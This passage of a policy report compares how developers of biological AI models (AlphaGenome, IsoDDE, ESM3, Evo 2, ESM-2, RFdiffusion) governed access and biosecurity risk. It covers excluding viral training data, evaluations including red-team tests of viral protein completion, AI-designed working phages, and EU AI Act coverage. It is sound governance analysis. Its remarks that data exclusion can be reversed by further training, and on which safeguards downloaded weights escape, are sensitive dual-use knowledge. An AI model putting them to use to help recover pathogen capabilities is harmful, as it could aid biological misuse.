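DeepMind has been somewhat less strict with the weights of AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how DNA sequences regulate genes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) limits use of the weights to non-commercial work by non-commercial organizations and individuals. But unlike people who receive AlphaFold 3's weights, these users may share copies outside their own organization if the recipients are also non-commercial and accept the same terms. This makes it much harder for Google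 to know who has the model.

The terms prohibit dangerous, illegal or malicious use, and Google can end a user's right to the model if the user breaks the terms. They do not include a biosecurity rationale for the restrictions, and as with AlphaFold 3, the most detailed conditions concern commercial use. The ban on malicious use does not help Google identify violators, though it gives Google legal grounds to act against any it finds.

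Isomorphic Labs took the opposite approach with its successor to AlphaFold 3, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), which it announced in February 2026. The company claimed that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins bind small molecules. On another test, of predicting how antibodies bind their targets, IsoDDE was about 76% accurate, compared with 48% for AlphaFold 3, according to Buntz. Some scientists informally call it "AlphaFold 4".

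IsoDDE has no public version. Isomorphic Labs (2026) was still describing it as proprietary in November, when the company raised $5 billion, and uses it for its own drug programmes and those of its partners. Scientists trying to build open alternatives have had to guess how it works. Isomorphic controls IsoDDE much more tightly than DeepMind ever controlled AlphaFold 3, and the company's need to protect a valuable product is enough to explain this. Johns Hopkins, however, wanted closed models to meet standards similar to those for open ones, and keeping IsoDDE secret would not by itself satisfy that request.

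Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (July 2026) sets out a joint policy with Isomorphic Labs. It describes a process of modelling threats, testing models, adding safeguards and monitoring use, which is close to what outside advisers recommend. But its example is Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and it does not specify whether AlphaGenome or IsoDDE goes through the same steps. It also contains no findings from the AlphaFold Server trial.

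DeepMind is trying to adapt SynthID, its method of marking AI-generated content, so that DNA manufacturers could recognize AI-designed sequences. It is also giving trusted researchers access to its latest systems to help them design vaccines and other countermeasures. Isomorphic Labs has set up a unit to work with governments and health authorities during an outbreak, using IsoDDE for the same purpose.

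DeepMind also supports a US federal framework for frontier AI safety and a bill that would make DNA synthesis screening mandatory, according to AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push*. Neither had become law when the article appeared.

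## What did EvolutionaryScale do for ESM3?

EvolutionaryScale let people download a small version of ESM3 and kept the larger, more capable versions on its own servers. Before training the small version, ESM3-open, the developers removed proteins from viruses and from other organisms that the US government regulates as dangerous. They then tested the effects of the removal and published the results. In 2026 the same team, by then part of the nonprofit Biohub, openly released a newer and larger model. Biohub reported risk assessments for that model but does not mention any data exclusion on the model's page.

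### A small open model and two larger hosted ones

EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 in June 2024, and *Science* published the paper on 16 January 2025, according to SciTechDaily. ESM3 comes in sizes of 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes ESM3-open, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for release to academic researchers.

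EvolutionaryScale offered the larger models only through an API. The API was in closed beta at launch, according to BiopharmaTrend, and the company gave priority to applicants whose work might advance science the most. The company did not mention any biosecurity check on applicants in its announcement. In January 2025 it opened the API to scientists in universities and industry.

ESM3-open's terms have also loosened. EvolutionaryScale first released it under a custom non-commercial licence, but by July 2026 the company's website described it as under the MIT licence, which is permissive and allows commercial use. Under those terms, the only real control left on ESM3-open is what the developers removed from it.

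The company gave no reason in the announcement for holding back the larger weights, but safety and business could both explain it. Its developers found that ESM3 gets better at solving hard design problems as it grows, so hosting the 98-billion-parameter model kept the most capable version under the company's control. But the company was also building specialized versions for drug design, and it would have struggled to charge for a model that competitors could download. Safety more clearly explains the data exclusion, because making a model worse at viral proteins has no obvious commercial benefit.

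### What the developers removed

A protein language model tends to do better on a protein if its training data contained many similar ones. Hayes et al. therefore removed proteins found almost exclusively in viruses and proteins from organisms on the Select Agents and Toxins List, a US government list of pathogens and toxins that laboratories may handle only under special rules. They also removed proteins that closely resembled those in either group. In total, they removed 10.6 million sequences, equivalent to about 0.4% of the 2.78 billion natural proteins in the training data.

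No outside body had told developers which data to exclude, so EvolutionaryScale used a list that the US health department already recommended to companies that screen DNA orders. The exclusion of viral proteins went well beyond that list, since most viruses are not on it. Hayes et al. mention no exception even for viruses that infect only bacteria. Such a broad rule is simple to apply and avoids hard judgements about which viruses are dangerous, but it also removes a lot of harmless data.

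The developers also limited what users can ask for. ESM3 accepts keywords that describe a protein's function, and Hayes et al. removed 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords (14%) from ESM3-open's vocabulary because they are associated with viruses or toxins. ESM3-open therefore can't interpret those keywords, which is different from being trained to recognize and refuse harmful requests.

### What the filtering changed

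To measure the effect of the filtering, Hayes et al. compared ESM3-open with a model of the same size, trained with the same amount of computing on unfiltered data. They tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations, using 217 sets of laboratory measurements, 28 of them on viral proteins. Johns Hopkins recommended this kind of comparison and viral benchmark to the US government in December 2024.

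| Test | Without filtering | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations on other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structures of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The first two rows give the correlation between predicted and measured effects, where 1 means the model ranked every mutation correctly. The third gives the accuracy of predicted structures on a scale from 0 to 1.

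ESM3-open scored 0.17, about the same as a simple table of common amino acid substitutions. Hayes et al. concluded that the model had learned essentially nothing about how the tested families of viral proteins evolve. This is good evidence that the filter worked on that task. But the unfiltered model wasn't very good at it either, and did worse than an older statistical method that doesn't use deep learning, so the filter removed a fairly modest ability.

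The filter had much less effect on structure prediction. ESM3-open still predicted the shapes of viral proteins almost as well as the unfiltered model, perhaps because viral proteins obey the same physical rules as other proteins. The published tests do not cover toxins or measure how well the model can generate new viral proteins. They also cover only the model as released, so they do not show whether the filter's effect would last if someone trained the model further.

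The filtering made little difference to ordinary users. On three standard sets of test proteins, ESM3-open's structure predictions scored within 0.02 of those from an unfiltered model of the same size. It was a bigger loss for scientists who study viruses. BioNTech and InstaDeep had adapted an earlier ESM model to spot worrying variants of the COVID virus, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. EvolutionaryScale cited this work in its announcement as an example of what open models make possible, but ESM3-open would probably be a worse starting point for a similar project.

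### Risk assessment and outside reviewers

Before the release, Hayes et al. asked scientific experts to review the risks and benefits, and gave them access to ESM3-open and a detailed technical report on the risk evaluations. The reviewers unanimously advised that the benefits greatly outweighed the potential risks. Hayes et al. don't name the reviewers, say how many there were, or explain how they chose them, so outsiders can't tell whether the group included anyone likely to object. Hayes et al. also don't specify a result that would have stopped the release.

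EvolutionaryScale still disclosed more about ESM3 than DeepMind did about AlphaFold 3. It published test scores that other scientists can check using the downloadable model, while DeepMind summarized its reasoning.

Hayes et al. wrote that they had followed principles for the responsible development of AI for biological design, apparently the 2024 pledge. The company's own framework, which resembles the pledge, commits it to communicating benefits and risks, evaluating models rigorously before public deployment, adopting precautions, and keeping government and civil society informed. The data exclusion went further than anything in the pledge.

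The published mitigations and evaluations concern only ESM3-open. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the API for the larger models includes safety filtering, but EvolutionaryScale's paper has no account of these models' risks comparable to the one for ESM3-open. The computing threshold that Johns Hopkins proposed would require an assessment of the 98-billion-parameter model but not of ESM3-open. EvolutionaryScale had a good reason to start with ESM3-open, since it could never recall that model after release, but the framework committed the company to evaluating every model before public deployment.

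### From ESM-2 to Biohub

Much of the EvolutionaryScale team had built ESM-2 at Meta and released it openly. *Recent advances in deep learning and language models for studying the microbiome* reports that ESM-2 came in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. The largest downloadable version was about ten times the size of ESM3-open. However, ESM3-open slightly outperformed a 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 at predicting which parts of a protein touch. ESM-2 remains available, and many developers have built on it.

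After ESM3, the team made ESM C, or ESMC, a model that represents protein sequences in a form other software can use. One version dates from December 2024. In May 2026, Phylo (2026), a company that offers the model on its platform, described the largest version, with 6 billion parameters, as "fully open for the first time", so EvolutionaryScale seems not to have released that version openly at first.

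In November 2025, Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropy bought EvolutionaryScale for an undisclosed sum and made it part of Biohub, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025). EvolutionaryScale's co-founder Alex Rives became Biohub's head of science. EvolutionaryScale had been a public benefit company, a business with a stated social purpose. When Biohub republished the ESM3 announcement, it removed the sentence about that status but kept the framework's four promises.

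On 27 May 2026, Biohub (2026) announced two models, ESMC and the structure predictor ESMFold2, and an atlas of protein sequences and predicted structures. It released the weights of ESMC 6B and ESMFold2 under an MIT licence. ESMFold2 can also help design proteins that bind to a chosen target. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that between 36% and 88% of its small designed proteins worked in laboratory tests on five targets in cancer and immunology. Biohub claims that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3, whose weights Google still restricts.

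Biohub set up a safety team to assess models before release. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that the organization assessed each part of the release, compared it with existing open models, and tested whether it would make particular misuse-related tasks easier. The details of the tests are in an appendix. Jassi Pannu, who led the work on capabilities of concern and helped write the outside guidance, is one of the paper's authors.

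| Model | Computing operations used in training | Who can download it | Reported measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3-open (2024) | About 2.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Anyone, at first only for non-commercial use | Data exclusion, keyword removal, risk evaluation, outside review |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No public download | Safety filtering on the API |
| ESMC 6B (2026) | 2.37 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Anyone, including companies | Risk assessment, risk evaluation, filtering on Biohub's platform |

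Biohub's own platform restricts keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins. Researchers with a legitimate need can request more access. This form of managed access helps the virologists whom ESM3-open served poorly, but the restrictions don't apply to the downloadable weights. Biohub's *ESMC 6B* page lists the sources of the training data but doesn't mention excluding any for safety. Unless the developers did so without noting it there, they abandoned data exclusion, the one measure that stays with a model after its release.

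Risk assessment therefore continued after the takeover and became more formal, while the restrictions on the model loosened. The safety team may have had good reasons for this, since its assessments informed the decision to release the weights and comparable models were already available. But the larger weights became public only after the EvolutionaryScale team joined a nonprofit, which has less need to sell access. This suggests that commercial interests were at least part of the reason for withholding them earlier.

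### Does the EU AI Act apply to ESM3?

EvolutionaryScale and Biohub took all these steps voluntarily. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must assess and mitigate serious risks, including the risk that a model makes biological weapons easier to develop. Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3's developers should have these duties, but conclude that the Act does not currently seem to impose them. The Act applies the systemic-risk category only to general-purpose models, and it is doubtful that ESM3 is one.

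To show why ESM3 should be covered, Qureshi and colleagues compared its abilities with seven steps in a biological attack and judged that it could make four easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and untested. Their model also treats several major practical obstacles, such as getting materials and laboratory access, as a single step. They cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

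#### What the wording supports

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many other systems. ESM3 clearly meets the last condition. Whether it meets the others depends on what counts as a distinct task. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, find sequences to fit a given shape and label a protein's functions. A biologist might call these distinct tasks, but they look like one specialty compared with what a chatbot can do.

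Parts of the Act support treating ESM3 as a general-purpose model. According to Recital 98, one of the explanatory notes before the main text, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, for example by predicting hidden parts of the data. Even ESM3-open fits that description. The Act's criteria for systemic risk also list biological sequences as a type of input or output, so legislators had biology in mind. But those criteria apply only to models that already count as general-purpose, and the mention of biological sequences could just as well apply to a language model that can also read DNA.

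Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, ESM3 probably isn't a general-purpose model. The Commission suggests treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. It reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects. It lists models of chess, weather and physical systems as examples that don't qualify. ESM3 accepts some English keywords, so Qureshi and colleagues are wrong that it takes no human-language input, but choosing keywords from a fixed list is very different from generating language.

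The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission could therefore decide that ESM3 is general-purpose and then designate it as a systemic risk, even though it falls below the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which general-purpose models qualify automatically. Qureshi and colleagues consider this the easiest short-term solution and also want the Commission to revise its guidelines. Amending the Act so that a model can pose a systemic risk without being general-purpose would take longer, but it fits their argument better because the danger of a protein model doesn't depend on how many unrelated things it can do.

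Qureshi and colleagues also make an error about computing power. They focus on ESM3-open because anyone can download it, and write that even the smallest ESM3 used 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That figure belongs to the largest version, according to the table in Hayes et al. ESM3-open used less than a thirtieth of the guidelines' threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so it would fall short even if the Commission dropped the language requirement. ESMC 6B would be a better example, since it exceeds the threshold and anyone can download it.

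#### What a legal duty would add

For ESM3-open, EvolutionaryScale had already done much of what the Act would require. A legal duty would matter more for the larger ESM3 models, whose risks the company has not publicly assessed in the same way. It would also prevent a new owner from abandoning risk assessment, whereas Biohub can currently change its policy at any time.

A duty to assess and mitigate risk might not bring back data exclusion, however. Qureshi and colleagues expect developers would typically respond by restricting access, which would conflict with Biohub's commitment to open science. Biohub might instead argue that its models add little to the risk from what is already available, and regulators would have to decide whether they agreed.

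The Act's exemption for models that serve only scientific research, which Qureshi and colleagues do not discuss, could also limit the effect of a designation. EvolutionaryScale offered its API to industry and planned products for drug companies, so it would have struggled to claim the exemption for ESM3 as a whole. A nonprofit that gives its models to researchers would have a stronger claim, although Biohub's MIT licence also allows commercial use.

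## What did the Arc Institute do for Evo 2?

The Arc Institute left one large group of viruses out of Evo 2's training data, then made the model fully open, so anyone can download its weights, code and data. Before the release, the developers checked that the model performed poorly on the excluded viruses, and several biosecurity researchers worked on the project as co-authors. The developers kept phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, in the training data. In 2026, scientists at Stanford and Arc reported that they had used the Evo models to design complete phage genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses.

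### A fully open release

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a model with 40 billion parameters and smaller versions with 7 billion and 1 billion. They posted the preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in March 2026. Scientists from Arc, the chip company NVIDIA, Stanford and two University of California campuses worked on the project. Training ran for several months on more than 2,000 NVIDIA processors, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

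The developers released the model's weights, the code for training and running it, and the full training dataset of about 8.8 trillion nucleotides, all under an open-source licence. Arc also built a website, Evo Designer, for people who can't run the model themselves. A year later, the abstract of the journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), still described the model as fully open. Arc's anniversary post, *Evo 2*, presented the project as a showcase for open science.

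Brixi and colleagues estimate that training the largest version of Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. That is about twice as much as the largest ESM3, whose weights EvolutionaryScale did not release. It is also more than twenty times the threshold at which Johns Hopkins had recommended a risk assessment two months earlier. The first Evo model took 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, well below that threshold.

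### A rule carried over from the first Evo

Arc posted the preprint on the first Evo model, *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*, on 27 February 2024, ten days before protein designers published their pledge. The developers trained the model on about 300 billion nucleotides from phages, bacteria and archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria). They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as humans, other animals and plants.

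For Evo 2, the developers reused the entire earlier dataset, added the genomes of about 15,000 eukaryotes, and again excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes. The exclusion probably had little effect on the first model, which covered microbes and had no data on the organisms these viruses infect. Evo 2 was trained on the genomes of humans, other animals and plants, so the absence of their viruses is a more noticeable gap.

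Public descriptions of the exclusion vary. Arc's announcement mentions "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", which would include bacteria and parasites. An interview published by Stanford University (2025) refers to the genomes of viruses in general, and BioNews' *evo 2 marks first year* refers only to viruses that infect humans. The Evo 2 paper, which is the best guide, describes removing viruses that infect any eukaryote and keeping phages, with no similar step for other kinds of pathogen. ESM3's exclusion covered a wider range of viruses and also some other pathogens.

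Like ESM3's rule, Evo 2's is simple to apply but removes many harmless viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues later used the same category, eukaryotic viruses, in their 2026 proposal on data governance.

### What the tests showed

To find out whether the exclusion had worked, Brixi and colleagues tested Evo 2 in three ways.

Evo 2's developers first measured perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts each letter of a sequence from the letters before it. A model that predicted every DNA letter with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, and one that guessed evenly among the four letters would have a perplexity of 4. The developers took short stretches at random from the genomes of viruses on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and compared the model's perplexity on them with its perplexity on other viruses.

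The second test, like the main test of ESM3-open, checked whether the model could predict the effects of mutations. Brixi and colleagues compared the probability Evo 2 gave each mutated sequence with laboratory measurements of how well the protein worked. They used 18 sets of measurements on proteins from viruses that infect humans, including influenza and HIV.

The third test was a form of red teaming, in which evaluators try to get a harmful result. The developers gave the model part of a known viral protein's sequence and measured how much of the rest it reproduced correctly. They used random sequences as a control.

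| Test | Result for the excluded viruses | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the sequence | Consistently high perplexity, meaning poor predictions | Lower perplexity for phages and for viruses that don't cause disease |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | No correlation with the measurements | About as good as leading protein language models on bacterial and human proteins |
| Completing a viral protein | Effectively random | Random sequences |

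These results are good evidence that Evo 2, as released, is of little use for work on human viruses. They cover generation as well as prediction, whereas the published tests of ESM3-open did not measure how well it could generate viral proteins. Having the model reproduce a known protein is also a sensible way to test whether it could design a new one, because a model that fails at this is unlikely to design new proteins successfully, and the evaluators didn't have to create anything dangerous.

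The tests are less conclusive about why the model does badly. EvolutionaryScale trained a second model on unfiltered data, so it could measure the effect of filtering. Brixi and colleagues don't report an unfiltered version of Evo 2, which would have been very expensive to train at full size. They compare the model's performance on viral proteins with its performance on bacterial and human ones, but the tests differed slightly. For the bacterial and human proteins, they had the DNA sequences from the original experiments. For the viral proteins, they had only the amino acid changes and had to translate these back into DNA, using the codon most common in human genes for each amino acid. Some of the difference in scores could come from that step, although it would not explain the results of the other two tests.

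The paper also gives few exact figures. The main text reports "no correlation" and "effectively random" generations, and the measurements appear in charts in the supplement. But because Arc released the model and its data, other scientists can repeat the tests to get their own figures.

In the same set of evaluations, the developers tested Evo 2 for ancestry bias. Many tools that predict whether a mutation causes disease tend to rate mutations found in people of non-European ancestry as more harmful. Evo 2 showed about as much of this bias as other models that don't use human population data. The test is unrelated to biosecurity, but it shows that the developers also considered harm from ordinary medical use.

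### The critics who became co-authors

Four of the paper's authors, all at Stanford, carried out its "safety, security, and ethics investigation": Steven Dillmann, Madelena Ng, Jassi Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard. According to Arc Institute, Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine, and members of her lab also helped the team plan a responsible release.

Ng, Pannu and Hernandez-Boussard co-wrote the August 2024 *Science* article that called voluntary commitments "necessary but insufficient". Brixi and colleagues cite that article for its warning that people might use open models in ways their developers did not expect. They then explain that they worked with these experts on the data exclusion and the evaluations, so some of the people who wrote the outside guidance also helped carry it out.

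Arc was more transparent about its advisers than the other two developers, Google DeepMind and EvolutionaryScale, which did not name theirs. Readers can look up the Evo 2 investigators and see that they had relevant expertise and a record of criticizing the field.

However, the investigators were not independent of the project. They are co-authors on the paper and work at the same university as several of the model's developers. The *Science* article had called for independent evaluations, but its computing threshold was about forty times what Evo 2 used.

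Brixi and colleagues published their test results and methods, along with a paragraph on risk. They wrote that they had assessed and mitigated potential concerns before release, in line with the 2024 pledge, although their data exclusion went further than the pledge required.

The Evo 2 team did not publish a full risk assessment. The paper does not list misuse scenarios or discuss who might attempt them or how much the model would help. It also does not specify a test result that would have stopped the release, or describe any disagreement among the investigators. The paper shows that excluding these viruses had the intended effect, but not how the team decided that the exclusion was enough.

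Even so, Epoch AI names Evo 2 as one of the few biology models whose developers reported assessing and evaluating the risks before release. Brixi and colleagues describe their work as one of the most comprehensive efforts of its kind, which is probably fair given how little most developers publish. They also say the field needs better evaluations and a wider choice of safeguards.

### Why exclusion suited an open release

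By publishing the weights, Arc gave up most other ways of preventing misuse. It can screen requests on its own website, but not those of people who run their own copies. The data exclusion means that every downloaded copy starts with the same weakness on the excluded pathogens. In its announcement, Arc said it had ensured that Evo 2 "would not return productive answers" about them. The model still responds to such requests, but with useless sequences, rather than refusing as a chatbot might.

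Brixi and colleagues argue that an open release lets other scientists examine the model, reproduce the results and build on them. Dave Burke, Arc's chief technology officer, compared Evo 2 to the core of an operating system, on which other people can build many applications. In the Stanford University interview, the team said it also wanted to share the model quickly because it could help with human disease. In one test, Evo 2 was more than 90% accurate at predicting which mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, were harmful. Excluding viruses did not prevent this use, but strict checks on users could have slowed it.

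Because Arc published Evo 2's training dataset, anyone with the skills can also check that the viruses are missing. When a developer keeps its training data private, outsiders have to take its word for what it left out. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of biological models, warns that private datasets can also leave outsiders unsure what a model can do.

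Exclusion from an open-weight model is not permanent protection, however, as Epoch AI cautions and Brixi and colleagues acknowledge.

This limitation matters because Johns Hopkins wanted developers to withhold the weights of any model that someone could readily modify to gain a capability of concern. No agreed test exists for this, so whether Evo 2 is such a model is a matter of judgement. Evo 2 is easier to judge against NTI's framework, because it closely matches the framework's example of a level 2 (low-risk) tool. Under the framework, the weights of such tools should go only to identifiable, legitimate users, but Arc doesn't check who downloads Evo 2's weights.

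The framework came too late for Evo 2, but Arc could apply it to a future version. Arc might reasonably reply that NTI's example doesn't account for data exclusion, and that a model deliberately trained without viruses needs fewer checks than one trained with them. Carter and Butchello don't explain how much leaving out viruses should lower a tool's rating.

### What virus researchers lose

The exclusion makes Evo 2 a poor tool for many scientists with good reasons to study viruses. A laboratory tracking a new influenza strain might want to know which mutations matter, and a vaccine developer might want to predict how a viral protein will change. Evo 2 can help answer such questions about human genes, but its predictions for viral genes are no better than chance.

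Because the rule covers all eukaryotes, it also affects people who don't work on human disease. Plant scientists lose help with viruses that damage crops, and vets lose help with viruses that infect livestock. Gene therapy researchers are affected too, because many gene therapies use a harmless human virus to carry DNA into a patient's cells. Brixi and colleagues included a protein from one such virus in their tests of the model.

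The paper describes no alternative for these researchers, such as giving approved users access to a hosted version that included the viruses. Biohub has since offered something similar on its own platform, but Arc would have had to train a second model, host it and check applicants, a large commitment for a nonprofit institute.

Some virus researchers have built their own models instead. One team trained *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses in large numbers, on viral data and explained why they considered the risk low. Only 0.2% of the viruses in its training set infect humans, and about 1% infect any mammal. They also argued that these few viruses probably had little influence on the model, which did not learn which organisms each virus infects. Their approach differs from Arc's. It keeps the model useful to virologists but relies on their argument that a small amount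 of sensitive data makes little difference.

The Evo developers kept phage genomes in the training data, so scientists who study phages lost nothing. Phages are useful in biotechnology, and doctors hope to use them against bacteria that resist antibiotics. The first laboratory evidence of what the Evo models can do with a whole genome also came from phages.

### Sixteen working phages

When Arc released Evo 2, the evidence that it could write genomes came from computer analysis. Brixi and colleagues used the model to generate sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome and found that nearly 70% of the genes resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for the first Evo. But a genome that looks realistic may still not work, because a single mistake can be fatal.

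In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used the Evo models to design new versions of the genome of ΦX174, a small phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, and tested whether they would work. The team made nearly 300 of the designs, according to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, and 16 (about 5%) produced viable phages.

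The working phages varied in how well they grew. King and colleagues confirmed by microscopy that one used a DNA-packaging protein only distantly related to ΦX174's. A mixture of the new phages killed strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural phages could not. This is the main practical benefit of the work, because bacteria can evolve resistance to phages just as they do to antibiotics.

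#### The precautions

The team's most important precaution was to use a phage, a type of virus that doesn't infect people. Samuel King, the study's first author, wrote when announcing the preprint in September 2025 that the team chose phages partly because they are "safe and feasible to test in the lab", and also mentioned their value in medicine (King, 2025). The phage they used, ΦX174, is also exceptionally well studied. Its genome was the first DNA genome ever sequenced, in 1977. Brian Hie, who led the work, told Science News that this existing knowledge would help the team see how new any changes were (*AI generated its first working genome*).

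Besides guarding against deliberate misuse, the data exclusion gave the researchers a second layer of protection. Both Evo models had learned from phages but not from viruses that infect humans, so they were much less likely to produce something that could infect the scientists using them.

#### What the study implies for the exclusion

The phage study makes the exclusion look more important. It showed that the Evo models can help design a complete working virus of a kind that was well represented in their training data. If the developers had included human viruses, they would have had much less reason to assume that the model's designs would fail. The study did not test the exclusion itself, since it concerned viruses that the developers had kept in the data.

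All the new phages were close relatives of an existing one, as *Large genome models used to design new viruses* points out, and most of the designs did not work. CAS adds that the number of designs a laboratory must make and test rises steeply as genomes get longer. A success with one of the smallest known genomes is therefore weak evidence of how soon anyone could design a much larger virus. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, from the international vaccine alliance Gavi, states that the study doesn't show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

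In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai of the University of Manchester called the study an important milestone. He thought it mattered well beyond phages because it suggested that genome language models were starting to learn the design principles of evolved genomes.

If Cai is right, the exclusion may matter less over time. A model that learns only the features of particular viruses will do badly on viruses its developers leave out, but one that learns general principles might do better. Scientific American describes this as an open question among biosecurity experts, who also don't know how quickly the ability to design viruses will improve. Evo 2's results on human viruses suggest that leaving out a whole group of viruses still has a strong effect. Developers would have to repeat those tests on each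 new model to find out whether the same exclusion still works.

King and colleagues said that their work raised important questions about biosafety and biosecurity, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*. They called for more effective safeguards and suggested preparing now in case someone develops a model that can design viruses that infect vertebrates.

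Gavi's article is more critical of open release. It says no single safeguard is likely to be enough, and recommends protection at several stages, from model development to DNA screening, laboratory oversight and outbreak preparation. Arc's exclusion applies to the first stage, while the others depend on DNA suppliers, laboratories and governments.

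## What have other developers done?

Several other prominent developers have published their models openly, and those that limit access often have reasons besides biosecurity. Meta's ESM-2, the most common starting point for other models in Epoch AI's survey, has been free to download since 2022. The Institute for Protein Design, which hosted the summit behind the 2024 pledge, also gives away the weights of its latest design model. NTI studied six organizations that had adopted or considered managed access, and three were still planning it.

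### ESM-2 and the models built on it

Meta released ESM-2 in August 2022, according to a copy of its code page on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, Lin, Akin and colleagues report training it on about 65 million different sequences from UniRef, a public protein database. Their main article does not mention removing any sequences for safety or assessing the potential for misuse. They released the code and weights under the permissive MIT licence.

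ESM-2 came out 14 months before NTI's first report on AI and the life sciences. Its release shows what a leading developer did before the guidance existed, so we can't treat it as a refusal to follow that guidance.

ESM-2 still matters because many developers have fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Epoch AI found 253 fine-tuned models in its 2026 survey, and 58 of them used ESM-2. The next most common base was ProtBERT, with 15, followed by AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2, with seven each. About a third of the fine-tuned models started from these four bases.

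*ESM-BBB-Pred*, one of the tools built on ESM-2, identifies short proteins that can cross from the blood into the brain. Hugging Face's download page for a medium-sized version of ESM-2 recommends fine-tuning the model for a wide range of tasks and does not discuss misuse. The page showed more than 2.1 million downloads in a single month in mid-2026, but there may be fewer users than downloads because one person or automated system can download the same file many times.

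Because Meta published ESM-2's weights, developers can adapt the model without asking permission, and Meta has no reliable way to find out what they make. A fine-tuned model starts with whatever the base model learned. If Meta had left dangerous viruses out of the training data, all 58 later models would have started with that gap, even if their developers had never thought about biosecurity. Further training could narrow the gap.

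Licence terms can also carry over to adapted models. If Meta had used the sharing limits that NTI later proposed for low-risk models, developers who adapted ESM-2 would have had to follow them. Meta released ESM-2 under the MIT licence, which has no such limits, so these developers can publish their adapted models for anyone to download.

A risk assessment of a model applies less well to fine-tuned versions, because fine-tuning can add abilities. Even if Meta had assessed ESM-2 and found little risk, that finding would not cover a version later trained on new laboratory data about a pathogen, so that version's developer would have to assess it separately.

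Meta could do little to change the terms now. It has archived the code repository, which closes it to further changes, but ecosyste.ms counted 660 copies by other users on GitHub. The research archive Zenodo has also held a public copy since January 2023, according to Meta AI's *ESM-2 and ESMFold-v0 Model Code and Weights* (2023).

Biohub, which much of the ESM-2 team later joined, offers its newer model, ESMC, in a similar way. On its code page, Biohub directs people who want to customize or fine-tune the model to the downloadable weights, so the people most likely to build something new with ESMC don't go through the platform's filters.

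### The Institute for Protein Design

The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design makes RFdiffusion, a series of models that design new proteins. These are diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually refine it, in this case into a protein structure.

The institute's director, David Baker, won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for computational protein design, and his laboratory released the first RFdiffusion in March 2023. Baker Lab's *RF diffusion now free and open source* (2023) describes the model as available to companies and non-profit groups "under a governed license". That licence appears to leave access open, since NVIDIA (2026), which began hosting the model in March 2026, lists it as BSD, a permissive type that doesn't require any check on users.

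Later versions of RFdiffusion were open too. According to the laboratory's *Designing antibodies with RFdiffusion* (2025), a version for designing antibodies is free to all scientists under the MIT licence. Rosetta Commons' *RFdiffusion2 is Now Available On GitHub* (2025) announced in September 2025 that RFdiffusion2, which can design more complex enzymes, was available on the code-sharing site GitHub.

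In December, the Institute for Protein Design released the weights and training code for RFdiffusion3. *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) describes it as a unified foundation model that can design proteins to interact with any type of molecule commonly found in living cells. The institute considered the training code particularly important because scientists can use it to adapt the model to new problems and add their own data. Baker said that researchers "from São Paulo to Nairobi" could download the same code his team uses, and that everyone would benefit from one laboratory's improvements.

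The announcement doesn't mention data exclusion, user checks or a risk assessment. Unlike Meta with ESM-2, the institute released RFdiffusion3 after NTI and Johns Hopkins had published advice for developers and Baker had signed the 2024 pledge. Signatories agreed to evaluate their software but not to publish the results, so the omissions don't show that he broke the pledge.

It is also unclear what safeguards RFdiffusion3 would need under the risk levels NTI published a month after the model's release. The model can design proteins with structures and sequences never seen before, which could raise its rating, but the announcement does not discuss how much it could help someone cause harm. An open release without user checks would fit NTI's advice only if RFdiffusion3 belongs at the lowest level.

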